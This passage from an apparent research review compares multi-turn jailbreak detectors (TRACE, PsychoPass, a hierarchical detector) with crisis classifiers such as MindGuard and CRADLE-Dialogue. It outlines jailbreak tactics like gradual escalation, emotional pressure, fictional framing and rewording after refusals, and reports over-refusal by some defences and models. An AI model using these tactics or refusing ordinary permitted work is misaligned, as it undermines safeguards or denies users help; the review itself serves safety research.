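The two plausibility ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. Both can be high when the evidence is plentiful but ambiguous, and both can be low when there is little evidence. A single likelihood ratio would be close to 1 in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish them. The idea comes from intelligence analysis, where analysts compare competing explanations side by side to avoid settling on one too early. Using two ratings seems to affect what the model does. When the adversarial rating was a middling 5 or 6, the model shifted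 from declining to allowing as the benign rating rose from 2 to 8.

For training data, Miah and colleagues ran five automated attack methods on a list of harmful tasks and collected 4,000 attack conversations. They added 2,400 ordinary dialogues on non-sensitive topics and 600 sensitive but benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the model assessments for the training set. Two graduate students independently labelled 200 examples, and they agreed closely with each other and slightly less closely with Claude.

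The model first learned to imitate these assessments. In a second stage, it produced eight attempts at each example and received rewards for the accuracy of its score, its list of cues and its reply. The reward for the score depends on *d*, the model's score minus the correct one:

| Error | Reward |
|---|---:|
| *d* = 0 | +1.0 |
| *d* = +1 (slightly too suspicious) | −0.2 |
| *d* = −1 (slightly too trusting) | −0.4 |
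| *d* of 2 or more in either direction | −1.0 |

Trusting an attacker slightly too much is therefore penalized twice as heavily as suspecting an innocent user slightly too much. This asymmetry probably does little harm to people in distress, because the score counts for 30% of the total reward and the asymmetry comes to only 0.06 points. Flatly refusing a request that deserves an answer loses 0.4 points through the reward for the reply, as much as answering it with harmful content.

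The reward is less helpful to a person in crisis who asks for something dangerous. When the correct action is to decline, a harmless reply that refuses outright and contains nothing informative earns the top mark. A reply that withholds the detail and then talks with the user about their situation can't earn a higher mark, and might earn a lower one if the grading model counts the support as informative content. TRACE's instructions do tell the model to offer a related alternative where a useful one exists, but the reward doesn't encourage it to keep talking with the person.

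Miah and colleagues used seven attack methods to test the model on 120 harmful tasks that they had kept out of training. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of tasks on which the attacker eventually got the harmful output, and how often the model fully answered harmless prompts that sound alarming.

| Model | Average attack success | Full answers to harmless prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
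| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, undefended | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| STAIR, the strongest rival defence | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR did better than TRACE against only one of the seven attack methods, and it achieved its safety by refusing nearly half of the harmless prompts. TRACE refused hardly more of them than the undefended model. TRACE also resisted two attack methods that it had not seen in training, which succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. The same training reduced average attack success on a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 77.0% to 13.8%.

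The 93.3% comes from isolated prompts, though, such as a composer's request for a theme for an erotic film. It doesn't show how TRACE treats a harmless conversation that grows steadily darker over 20 turns.

### Are there people in distress among the 600?

The sensitive-but-benign conversations are the part of TRACE's data most likely to include someone in distress. Miah and colleagues built them from *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. *OR-Bench* started by asking a language model for prompts that other models would reject, in ten categories including self-harm. For TRACE, a verifying model picked 600 prompts that a safe model should answer. A language model then invented up to three earlier turns that led step by step to each prompt.

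Some of the 600 may therefore touch on self-harm as a topic. Miah and colleagues don't report the mix of topics or mention any users in distress. A synthetic conversation of at most four turns also leaves little room for a user's mental state to worsen.

The selection rule matters even more than the topics. All 600 conversations end with a request that the model should answer in full, so none shows a suicidal person asking for something the model should withhold. Distress looks most like an attack in that case, and the model has no example of it labelled as anything other than an attack. The 600 do at least teach the model that a conversation can move gradually towards a sensitive question without being an attack.

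Harmless examples of this kind seem to make a large difference. One attack method succeeded 0.8% of the time against a variant without the 600 conversations and with a simpler reward for replies, compared with 20.8% against the full version. But the variant also refused 36.7% of the prompts in one harmless set, compared with 7.0% for the full version. Miah and colleagues changed the data and the reward together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that a model can become very hard to attack by treating every sensitive subject as a threat, which would badly fail people who want to talk about suicide.

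### PsychoPass: the path of a conversation

TRACE uses written reasoning about what the user wants. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) measures the shape of the conversation instead of judging intent. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers that serve as coordinates, and texts with similar content usually lie close together. If each message is a point, a conversation is a path from one point to the next.

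Ozmen and Majumdar described each path with a few simple quantities. Path length, *L*, is the sum of the distances between successive messages. Displacement, *D*, is the straight-line distance from the first message to the last. Directness is *D*/*L*. Suppose a conversation has four messages, with 1 unit between each message and the next, and 1.5 units between the first and the last. Then *L* is 3, *D* is 1.5 and directness is 0.5. A conversation that moves in a straight line would score 1, and one that ends near its starting point would score close to 0. Other features measured how the coordinates rose and fell over time, such as the longest run in which a coordinate never increased.

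The researchers generated 7,525 attacks on four models, using an automated attacker limited to eight turns. Simple classifiers used the features to separate successful attacks from failed ones. Their AUROC was 0.991, which is almost perfect, but nearly all of that performance came from conversation length. Failed attacks used all eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because path length grows with every turn and carried the same information.

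Ozmen and Majumdar then compared only the first six turns of 2,926 conversations. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the encoder and the classifier. They converted the AUROCs into a standard measure of separation, *d*′, assuming bell-shaped distributions and no link between length and shape within each group:

AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 3.35, and 0.70 to about 0.74. Since 0.74² is about 5% of 3.35², length accounts for roughly 95% of the squared separation. The researchers deserve credit for checking this, and their advice to report results with and without equal lengths would improve many studies of long conversations.

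With only the first two turns, the AUROC was still above chance at 0.61, while Llama Guard 4, a classifier that detects harmful content, did no better than guessing when given only the first four of the six turns.

Every conversation in this study was an attack, so PsychoPass doesn't show how to separate attackers from ordinary users, let alone from users in crisis. A high score means that an attack resembles others that worked. The data can't show how often the method would wrongly flag a student, a novelist or someone in a worsening crisis, though Ozmen and Majumdar present it as an early warning of attacks in progress.

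This kind of monitor might be more useful as a check on the model. The researchers interpret one of the surviving features, a long run of movement in one direction, as the model gradually conceding ground. A model can also concede ground to a deluded user by agreeing a little more in each reply. If the interpretation is right, the monitor could warn that the model is drifting without having to identify who is pushing it, though the study didn't test this.

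### The hierarchical detector: messages first, then the conversation

Reading a long conversation in one go takes a lot of computation, which Hu and colleagues designed their detector to reduce. A standard transformer compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other, so 24 messages of 256 tokens each require about 38 million comparisons in each layer. Their detector first encodes each message separately, which reduces this to about 1.6 million, and condenses each one into a short summary. A second, smaller network then processes the summaries in order, along with who wrote each message, and can use individual words when a summary isn't enough.

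The detector was trained on 98,626 conversations, just under half of them attacks, and tested on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model in the comparison, caught 78.3%, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. These results are impressive for a detector that needs little enough compute to run on every conversation.

The detector raised fewer false alarms when it could look back at the words of the conversation. When Hu and colleagues removed that ability and left only the sequence of summaries, recall barely changed, at 90.8%, but the false positive rate rose to 5.1%. They found that the sequence alone also triggered on harmless instructional conversations, so the way a conversation develops can resemble an attack even when its words don't.

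How far the 2.8% applies to people in distress depends on the 8,182 harmless conversations in the test:

| Harmless conversations | Number |
|---|---:|
| Everyday dialogues, some real and some synthetic | 6,665 |
| Generated conversations built to resemble attacks, run long or contain polite follow-ups | 1,056 |
| Security discussions and other technical or sensitive-adjacent topics | 382 |
| Empathetic dialogues and research on attacking AI models | 79 |

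Only the last row lists anything like emotional support, and it makes up less than 1% of the total. At its published rate of 2.8%, the detector raised about 230 false alarms, so it could have flagged all 79 conversations in that row and still achieved that rate. The everyday dialogues include 2,800 real ones from a public dataset, and a few of those users may well have been in distress, but Hu and colleagues did not count how many. The benchmark also doesn't establish how many false alarms the detector would raise on real traffic.

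The training data may teach the detector to mistake distress for an attack. One class of attack, with 4,657 conversations, consists of users who are refused and then try other approaches, including emotional appeals, until the model gives in. Many users in this class plead with the model after a refusal, and all of them are attackers.

Hu and colleagues dealt with a similar mistake. Thanks can look like the turns that follow a refusal in an attack, so their benchmark has 390 short conversations with polite follow-ups. A benchmark could also include conversations in which users express despair.

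### The cues that attackers and people in distress share

Several of TRACE's 11 cues would be familiar to a crisis counsellor. "Emotional pressure" covers distress, urgency, desperation and guilt. "Rapport-building" covers flattery, familiarity and a sense of a shared relationship. "Gradual escalation" means the conversation narrows, turn by turn, towards harmful specifics. A lonely user who depends on a chatbot and is moving from vague hopelessness towards a plan could show all three.

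TRACE is not unusual in this respect. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreak techniques, has a category for persuasion through emotion, praise and reminders of past cooperation. Attackers use these techniques, so a detector that ignored them would miss attacks.

Miah and colleagues tried to limit the overlap. Under their instructions, distress counts as emotional pressure only if it seems aimed at weakening the model's caution "rather than simply providing context", and ordinary politeness doesn't count as rapport-building. They also warn against marking a cue just because a subject is sensitive. This is sensible, but it requires judging why the user mentioned their distress, which is what's in doubt.

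In TRACE's tests, the share of attack turns with at least one cue rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% by the seventh, while in benign conversations it stayed close to zero. Miah and colleagues take this as evidence that the cues respond to manipulation and not to sensitive subjects. But the benign dialogues they collected for training avoided sensitive subjects altogether. If the benign conversations in this comparison did too, the rate would be near zero even if the cues did respond to sensitive subjects.

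Suppose, with invented numbers, that emotional appeals occur in 40% of attacks, 2% of ordinary conversations and 40% of conversations with people in crisis. An appeal is then 20 times more likely in an attack than in an ordinary conversation, so a detector trained only on those two groups will learn to rely on it. But the likelihood ratio between an attack and a crisis is 1, so an appeal doesn't help tell them apart. The real numbers could be better or worse, but none of the three studies measured them.

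Gradual change is probably the cue that distress shares most fully with attacks, because people often reveal their troubles a little at a time. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 visits to British family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss.

To test how chatbots handle this, Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios in which a user asks for everyday help over 21 turns and gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The hints came either in one message or scattered through the conversation. Four models from different companies met the support workers' standard in 26–59% of conversations when the hints came in one message, but in only 3–6% when they were scattered. Two Claude models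 did much better, at 68–97% and 59–87%.

Many chatbots miss a user's slow decline, while attack detectors check for slow change but can label it only as an attack. If a system used both, its first response to a user's gradual decline might be a security flag.

The invented story about the man who has stopped answering his phone shows how this could happen. The sixth message would probably carry two of TRACE's cues, a fictional frame and gradual escalation. It would score 4, because a natural answer would contain dangerous detail, and TRACE would decline. Withholding the detail is right, but the hidden assessment would class the user as a disguised adversary, because the scale has no category for a sincere person who asks for something dangerous. TRACE's instructions don't tell the model to ask how the user is, either at this score or at a score of 2, where they tell it to answer fully and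 leave out unsolicited safety disclaimers.

### Signals that might tell them apart

The table marks each signal as either shared by attacks and deterioration or possibly able to tell them apart. "Attack cue" in the last column means researchers have tested a detector that uses the signal to separate attacks from harmless conversations. They tested these cues in groups, so the results don't show how much each one contributes.

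| Signal | In an attack | In deterioration | Marked as | Tested or conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to distress or urgency | Lower the model's guard | Express real distress | Shared | Tested as an attack cue only |
| Warmth towards the model | Prepares a later request | Reflects loneliness or dependence | Shared | Tested as an attack cue only |
| Gradual darkening | Makes each step look small | Follows the person's decline | Shared | Tested as an attack cue and, separately, in scripted distress |
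| Fictional framing | Disguises the request | Makes it easier to talk about oneself | Shared | Tested as an attack cue only |
| What the user asks for | Always some harmful output in the end | Often relief or company, sometimes the same output | Possibly discriminating | Conjecture |
| Reaction to a refusal | New pretext, same goal | Hurt, shame, anger or leaving | Possibly discriminating | Persistence tested as an attack cue; the contrast is conjecture |
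| Reaction to an offer of help | Ignores it or plays along | Accepts, hesitates or declines | Weakly discriminating at best | Studied in people at risk, with mixed results; conjecture for attackers |
| Consistency of the personal account | May change with each pretext | Facts hold while feelings swing | Possibly discriminating | Conjecture |

The user's request seems the most promising of the four candidates. An attacker has to ask for the harmful output sooner or later, so a long, dark conversation without any such request is probably not an attack. The subject of the request matters too, because a suicidal crisis does little to explain many kinds of harmful request, such as one for malware. Attacks and crises are hardest to tell apart when the request concerns self-harm, or poisons and weapons that the user could turn on themselves or someone else.

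A request for dangerous detail is only weak evidence of an attack, because people in danger make such requests too. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how models respond to mental health crises, finds them generally reliable when distress is explicit but less so when users hint at risk or seek information about harmful behaviour. A request for a method is therefore a reason to withhold the method and ask about suicide.

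TRACE's instructions treat repeated rewording after refusals as a "strong adversarial signal", even if the latest version is milder. This is reasonable for requests about malware but riskier for a person in crisis, who may also try again because they still want an answer or because the refusal felt like a rejection. The changes between attempts may be more informative than the number of attempts. An attacker might stop claiming to be writing a novel and claim to be a nurse while still asking for the same detail, whereas a hurt user might stop asking and talk about the refusal. PsychoPass's data can't settle this, because they include no users in distress and the automated attacker could delete up to two refused exchanges in each attack and try again from the same point.

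Offering a helpline doesn't reliably identify attackers, who have no use for one, because many suicidal people don't want one either. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* describes "help negation", a pattern in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, and concludes that a first refusal should be expected. Participants in *Person-centred suicide prevention*, an interview study, said that being suicidal eventually drained their ability to accept help. One couldn't answer when asked about going into hospital, but later felt that admission had been necessary. Some also feared that asking for help early or repeatedly would get them dismissed as attention-seekers.

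The survey evidence is less clear. *Suicide literacy, suicide stigma, and help-seeking attitudes among men* found that, at an Irish university, men at greater risk of suicide tended to have more negative attitudes to seeking help. The link was weak. Each extra point of risk went with a change of 0.15 points on the attitude scale, where the men's scores had a standard deviation of 4.5. By contrast, *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults*, a review, lists suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts among the factors that increase help-seeking. Differences in age or sex could explain the disagreement, as could the difference between people's attitudes to seeking help and whether they seek it. In any case, a detector that counted declining a helpline as evidence of an attack would penalize some of the people in most danger.

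Accepting help also proves little, because an attacker who feigns distress can thank the model for a helpline number and continue the attack. Asking what makes the offer hard to accept may be more useful. Someone who fears the police or has had a bad experience with a helpline can say so, and the model can then suggest something else. In the study of declined referrals, only 173 of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked what made it hard to accept.

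Some attack detectors already check for consistency. *Cognitive Firewall* runs three checks before the model replies, including one for consistency, and blocks the message if any of them fails. For a user in distress, a consistency check would need to separate facts from feelings. Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall within hours, so a person who wanted to die at nine and feels fine at eleven is not contradicting themselves. Changes in facts are harder to explain, such as when a user describes the same dying person first as a friend, then as a character in a novel, and then as a patient.

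Changing facts in a user's story are limited evidence of an attack. Some people in crisis first describe their problem as a friend's because they aren't ready to say it is their own. Automated attackers can plan a persona before the first message and keep to it, so a consistent story doesn't guarantee honesty. When the facts change, it makes sense to ask what is really going on, as 988's counsellors do, but the change isn't a good reason to stop talking to the user.

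## Classifiers that detect a developing crisis

Crisis classifiers estimate only whether the latest message, read with the earlier ones, signals danger to the user or someone else. Their designers assume that distress is genuine and include no label for an attacker, whereas attack detectors such as TRACE have no label for a sincere person in danger.

### What the labels cover

General-purpose moderation models mostly sort text by topic, so they may treat a user who mentions a suicide attempt from ten years ago like one who is considering an attempt tonight. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell these cases apart. Most of the team work at Sword Health, a digital health company. They drew up three labels with clinical psychologists, and MindGuard assigns one to each user message.

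| Label | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Safe | Everyday stress, depression or anxiety without suicidal thoughts, past trauma, figures of speech such as "drowning in work" |
| Self-harm | Direct or indirect suicidal thoughts, questions about methods, extreme hopelessness with signs of intent, past attempts linked to current thoughts |
| Harm to others | Threats against particular people, violent thoughts with a target, talk of weapons, abuse or neglect of a dependant |

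A message labeled "safe" needs no urgent response, though it can still be very sad. In the training data, the label even covers passive thoughts of death if the person also has strong reasons to live. The two unsafe labels are separate because clinicians have different duties in each case. They usually work on a safety plan with a suicidal patient, but a threat against someone else may oblige them to protect that person or report the threat.

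In the invented story about the man who has stopped answering his phone, MindGuard would probably label the first five messages as safe. The sixth asks about a method, so MindGuard might label it as self-harm even though the question is about a character. That label would prompt the chatbot to check on the user. TRACE would class the same user as a disguised adversary, so a developer running both systems could get a crisis warning and an attack warning about the same message.

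MindGuard has no label for mania or delusion. A user who has hardly slept for a week and believes they are on a secret mission could pass as safe until they threatened someone or talked about dying.

### Training on invented patients

Conversations that contain an acute crisis are rare and private, so Farinhas and colleagues generated their own. They worked with clinical experts to write roughly 300 scenarios, each describing a patient's background, how the patient talks and how the risk develops. The risk grows gradually in some scenarios, stays ambiguous in some and recedes in others. GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, played the patient. A second model, which was not given the scenario, played the therapist.

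GLM-4.6 then labelled the patient's messages. It was given all of them at once, so it could use later messages to interpret earlier ones. It labelled each conversation five times, and each message received its most common label. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, about 38% of them unsafe.

In use, MindGuard receives only the messages so far, so it is trained to predict what a reader with hindsight would conclude. This could help it detect early signs that look minor when they appear. It could also make it flag vague remarks that usually don't lead to danger, because danger is far more common in the training data than in real conversations.

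The judge's instructions allow a message to count as safe again once the user calms down or withdraws a threat. This should keep a chatbot from treating the rest of the conversation as an emergency. But suicidal thoughts can return within hours, so a safe label doesn't mean the chatbot can drop the subject.

### How many crises it catches

For the test set, ten licensed psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapist model. Each conversation lasted 25 minutes and had at least ten patient messages. Three other psychologists labelled 1,134 of these messages from 67 conversations. Only 3.7% of the messages (about 42) were unsafe, but a quarter of the conversations contained at least one.

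The table shows how many safe turns each classifier would wrongly flag when its threshold is set to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe ones. B stands for billions of parameters, a rough measure of model size.

| Classifier | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
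| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict setting | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |

MindGuard 8B started as Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, so the fall from 25.7% to 5.4% is probably the best evidence that the clinical training worked. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because Qwen3Guard-Gen has fixed categories that differ from MindGuard's. The lead over Llama Guard is less certain because, with only about 42 unsafe turns, one extra miss lowers recall by more than two percentage points.

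At 95% recall, the 8B model would catch about 40 unsafe turns and wrongly flag about 59 safe ones. More than half of its flags would be false alarms, and the proportion would be higher in everyday traffic, where crises are rarer.

Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether the classifier changes what a chatbot does. They wrote 145 scripts for simulated patients and ran each five times. The patient begins with something ordinary, such as stress at work, and reveals a crisis at a set turn. If the classifier flags the message, the therapist model receives a hidden instruction to respond to the danger.

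The study calls the simulated patient an "attacker" and counts an "attack success" when the therapist model misses the crisis and carries on with ordinary therapy. These terms come from security testing and are confusing here. Some of the simulated patients ask about methods, but the measure doesn't depend on whether they get an answer.

With GLM-4.6 as the therapist and no classifier, the system missed 25.1% of crises. Adding MindGuard 4B cut this to 7.6%, a 70% reduction, while the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard 120B reduced the miss rate by 44%. MindGuard also reduced harmful engagement, in which the therapist model normalizes, encourages or helps with something dangerous, from 13.7% to 3.3%.

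These results are encouraging, but GLM-4.6 played the patients in the training data, labelled their messages and judged the outcomes of this test. If it misses some kind of distress, MindGuard may have learned to miss it too, and the test may not reveal this. The psychologists' test set doesn't have this problem. The scripts also introduce the crisis at a fixed point, so they test the response to sudden disclosures better than the response to slow decline.

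### From a flag to a better reply

In MindGuard's test, a therapist model could pass just by showing a helpline number. Sword Health's later system does more to shape the chatbot's reply. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. First, a classifier like MindGuard checks each message and errs on the side of flagging. A larger reasoning model then reviews each flag and dismisses those caused by figures of speech, past events without current danger, or academic discussion. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions based partly on the C-SSRS and on safety planning. When the signal is ambiguous, the system instructs the chatbot to ask questions before it escalates, much as a 988 counsellor would.

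The team generated 662 conversations with simulated patients, based on 200 profiles drawn from accounts of mental health problems on Reddit. Five psychologists labelled the conversations. The system caught 92% of the conversations that contained risk and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. Nearly all the false alarms concerned harm to others. Accuracy did not fall measurably in conversations of 19 turns or more.

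The psychologists also judged whether the chatbot's response was proportionate, meaning it asked about the danger and offered suitable help without overreacting. The estimated chance of a proportionate response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. These estimates are imprecise, and the gain for GPT-5-chat could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points.

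Ratings of rapport improved somewhat for Qwen and did not change detectably for GPT-5-chat. In Judd's study, by contrast, one model stopped inviting people to talk as the signs of risk accumulated. A safety protocol can avoid that effect if its instructions tell the chatbot to stay engaged.

The second stage might mistake a suicidal person's question for academic discussion if the person presents it as research. The chatbot would then have to withhold the detail without any warning from the classifier.

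All of these patients were simulated. Ash, a mental health chatbot already in use, has a separate guardrail classifier that its developers trained on real usage data. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) evaluates Ash's safety using 20,000 real conversations but, according to Areias and colleagues, does not report how accurate the classifier is.

### Why timing is harder than recognition

A classifier that recognizes a crisis ten messages late may have high accuracy but be of little use to the person. In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CRADLE-Dialogue to measure the timing of detection. They used GPT-5 to turn Reddit posts into 600 dialogues of about 15 turns each, between a user and a listener such as a friend, a therapist or a stranger online. Their instructions to GPT-5 varied whether the crisis emerged early,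 in the middle or late in the dialogue.

Four mental health professionals then labelled the dialogues, marking an Alert at the first ambiguous sign that would worry a clinician and a Confirm at the point where a specific crisis becomes explicit. Both labels record whether the danger is ongoing or past, but only the Confirm names the type of crisis, because the type can't be known at the Alert. The seven types are passive suicidal thoughts, active suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, child abuse, sexual harassment and rape. Like MindGuard, the benchmark leaves out mania and delusion.

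In one dialogue, a user begins by saying that they need to report something but have badly messed up. The experts labelled this an ongoing Alert. Three of the six models shown for this case gave the same label, and the other three detected nothing. Two messages later, the user explains that an ex "was abusing me", that they never reported it, and that they are now stuck because there is no paperwork. The experts labelled this a Confirm for ongoing domestic violence. All six models detected domestic violence but labelled it as past.

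Byun and colleagues attribute the mistake to the past tense. A chatbot that made it might offer sympathy about an old relationship and never ask whether the user is safe tonight. The mistake is understandable, since the user never says outright that the abuse continues, but a chatbot can ask whether it does.

The benchmark scores models with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

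A score of 1 is perfect, and a model that flags everything scores badly because its precision is low. In the table, "anywhere" means that a correct label counts at any turn in the dialogue, while "exact turn" means that it counts only at the correct turn.

| Model | Confirm labels, anywhere | All labels, anywhere | All labels, exact turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
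| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B after crisis training | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

Every model scores 13 to 20 points lower when it also has to find the right turn. Including the Alerts lowers scores much less. Flagging more often doesn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest recall at the exact turn, but it also flagged 24.5% of the turns on which the experts had marked nothing.

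The exact-turn score is harsh because it counts a label one turn late as a complete miss. The experts also struggled with timing. Two experts labelled each dialogue independently and differed on at least one turn in 277 of the 600 dialogues. For ongoing Alerts, the F1 between two experts ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, depending on the pair and the round. Claude scored 0.49 against the final labels, which suggests that it agrees with the experts roughly as well as they agree with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash date from late 2025. Newer models may do better on explicit crises, but no model can score much higher on Alerts while clinicians disagree this much about where to place them.

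Areias and colleagues found something similar. Their system first flagged risk an average of 1.9 turns after the first psychologist did, although the median delay was zero. When two psychologists disagreed about when risk first appeared, they were also about two turns apart. So the delay may not be much of a defect, especially since the comparison was with whichever psychologist flagged risk first.

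More computation doesn't seem to reduce missed cases. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a method that varies how many times a model judges a case, instead of using a fixed number. This cut false positives by 40% but left the share of missed cases unchanged. The paper concludes that label quality is probably the limit.

Sometimes there is also no early sign. In CRADLE-Dialogue, only 203 of the 417 dialogues that contain a Confirm also contain an Alert, so about half of the explicit disclosures came without any ambiguous warning that the experts could identify. GPT-5 wrote the dialogues to a schedule, so the proportion in real life may differ. *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese group chats, provides similar evidence. Models recognized harmless chats from the first 30% of the messages, but mostly missed suicide attempts, the most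 serious category, until they were given most of the conversation.

CRADLE-Dialogue instructs models to label only crises the user has personally experienced, and to ignore hypothetical cases and other people's crises. This prevents many false alarms, but it also means a model following the rules should ignore a user's own despair when the user describes it as a friend's or a character's. In the invented story, only the fourth message, about barely sleeping, concerns the user directly, and it might be too ordinary to warrant an Alert.

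### Notes that carry risk between conversations

MindGuard and its successor assess each conversation without information from earlier ones. OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, are meant to supply that information. For example, a user might write on Monday that they wish they wouldn't wake up, then open a new chat on Thursday and ask a question that looks harmless on its own but whose answer could help them hurt themselves. OpenAI uses a model trained for safety reasoning to write a short factual note about the first chat. ChatGPT can then consider the note in the second chat and withhold the dangerous detail or ask how the user is.

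OpenAI's notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they too leave out mania and delusion unless they lead to one of these dangers. ChatGPT uses a note only when it bears on a serious safety concern, not for general memory or personalization. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

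OpenAI reported that an update improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it didn't give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase, the old rate was at most two-thirds, because a higher rate would have risen above 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%. Either way, before the update, at least a third of the responses in the long self-harm tests were not the safe responses OpenAI intended.

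Seven months earlier, the company had reported over 95% reliability in a different set of long conversations. Both figures can be right if the newer tests were harder, since such scores depend heavily on the choice of test. The smaller gain for harm to others, 16%, may reflect a higher starting rate rather than a worse result.

OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score could mean that nearly all the notes have small flaws or, if the scale starts at 1, that five in six are perfect and one in six gets the lowest score. The difference matters because a note changes how ChatGPT treats a person in later conversations.

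The post treats distress and harmful intent together. It refers to earlier signs of either and describes a single cautious response: refusing the dangerous part, de-escalating and guiding the user towards support. This is sensible for the reply itself, since withholding the dangerous detail and staying in the conversation suit both cases.

Self-harm and threats to others need separate treatment when the company considers acting outside the chat, because OpenAI's 2025 policy allowed police referrals for threats to others but not for self-harm. A note saying that a user "sought dangerous information" could lead a reviewer to the wrong conclusion. It seems better to record the date and what the user wrote, which leaves the motive open.

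### Privacy and the cost of a wrong note

A safety summary records something many people have told nobody else. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that users expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but that effective prevention often depends on sharing information. OpenAI's post doesn't explain whether users can read, correct or delete the summaries. Someone who discovers that what they said on a bad night in March still affects ChatGPT's answers in April may say less next time, which would give the system less to detect.

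OpenAI has tried a more private design for business customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal without revealing the text. A similar system might work for distress, but the signal wouldn't include what had happened or what had helped last time, so it would be more useful for making ChatGPT cautious than for helping it support the user.

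A wrong note can make the model too careful. If a novelist's questions about a character produced a note about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT might limit its help with the book for weeks. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, measured a related effect by adding a short user biography to tasks that models carry out with tools. On the harmless tasks, GPT-5.2 scored an average of 62.3% with no biography, 55.7% with a bland one, and 51.9% when that biography also mentioned a mental health condition. Several models also refused harmless tasks more often. More than half of GPT-5.2's drop came from having any biography, some models barely changed, and not every effect remained significant after statistical correction. Even so, one sentence about mental health seems able to make some models less useful for everyday work.

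Notes can also make the model underreact. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how stored memories cause models to make mistakes, lists cases in which a model uses a stored record of its earlier reassurance to play down symptoms that have since worsened. It also describes models that treat a tentative early impression as a settled diagnosis.

An assistant that remembers a user accurately can still give advice too early. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) based simulated users on chat histories donated by 22 people. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that kept notes, and in most runs a crisis occurred halfway through. Advice counted as too early if, for example, it pushed long-term steps on someone who was still shaken. In the sessions where a crisis arose or the user returned to it, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early, compared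 with 2.3% in comparable calm stretches.

The assistant also stayed in crisis mode too long, mainly after anxiety crises. Once those users were ready for longer-term support, 25.9% of its advice was still aimed at an earlier stage of recovery, compared with 12.2% in calm stretches. It often failed to follow up on suicidal crises. In 59% of the scored sessions where users didn't mention the crisis again, it omitted support that clinicians expected, compared with 31% where they did. Min and colleagues tested only one assistant, an open model with 31 billion parameters, and a small model played the users. Their results still suggest that a note needs an expiry date and some record of recovery.

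Relying too heavily on a user's history can also make a system miss a crisis disclosed early on. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) covers tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which infers that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. The Institute also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. OpenAI disputes the findings about alerts. If the inference is right, a teenager who opens a new account and immediately discloses a plan would be the least likely to set off an alert.

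## Cases that fit neither label cleanly

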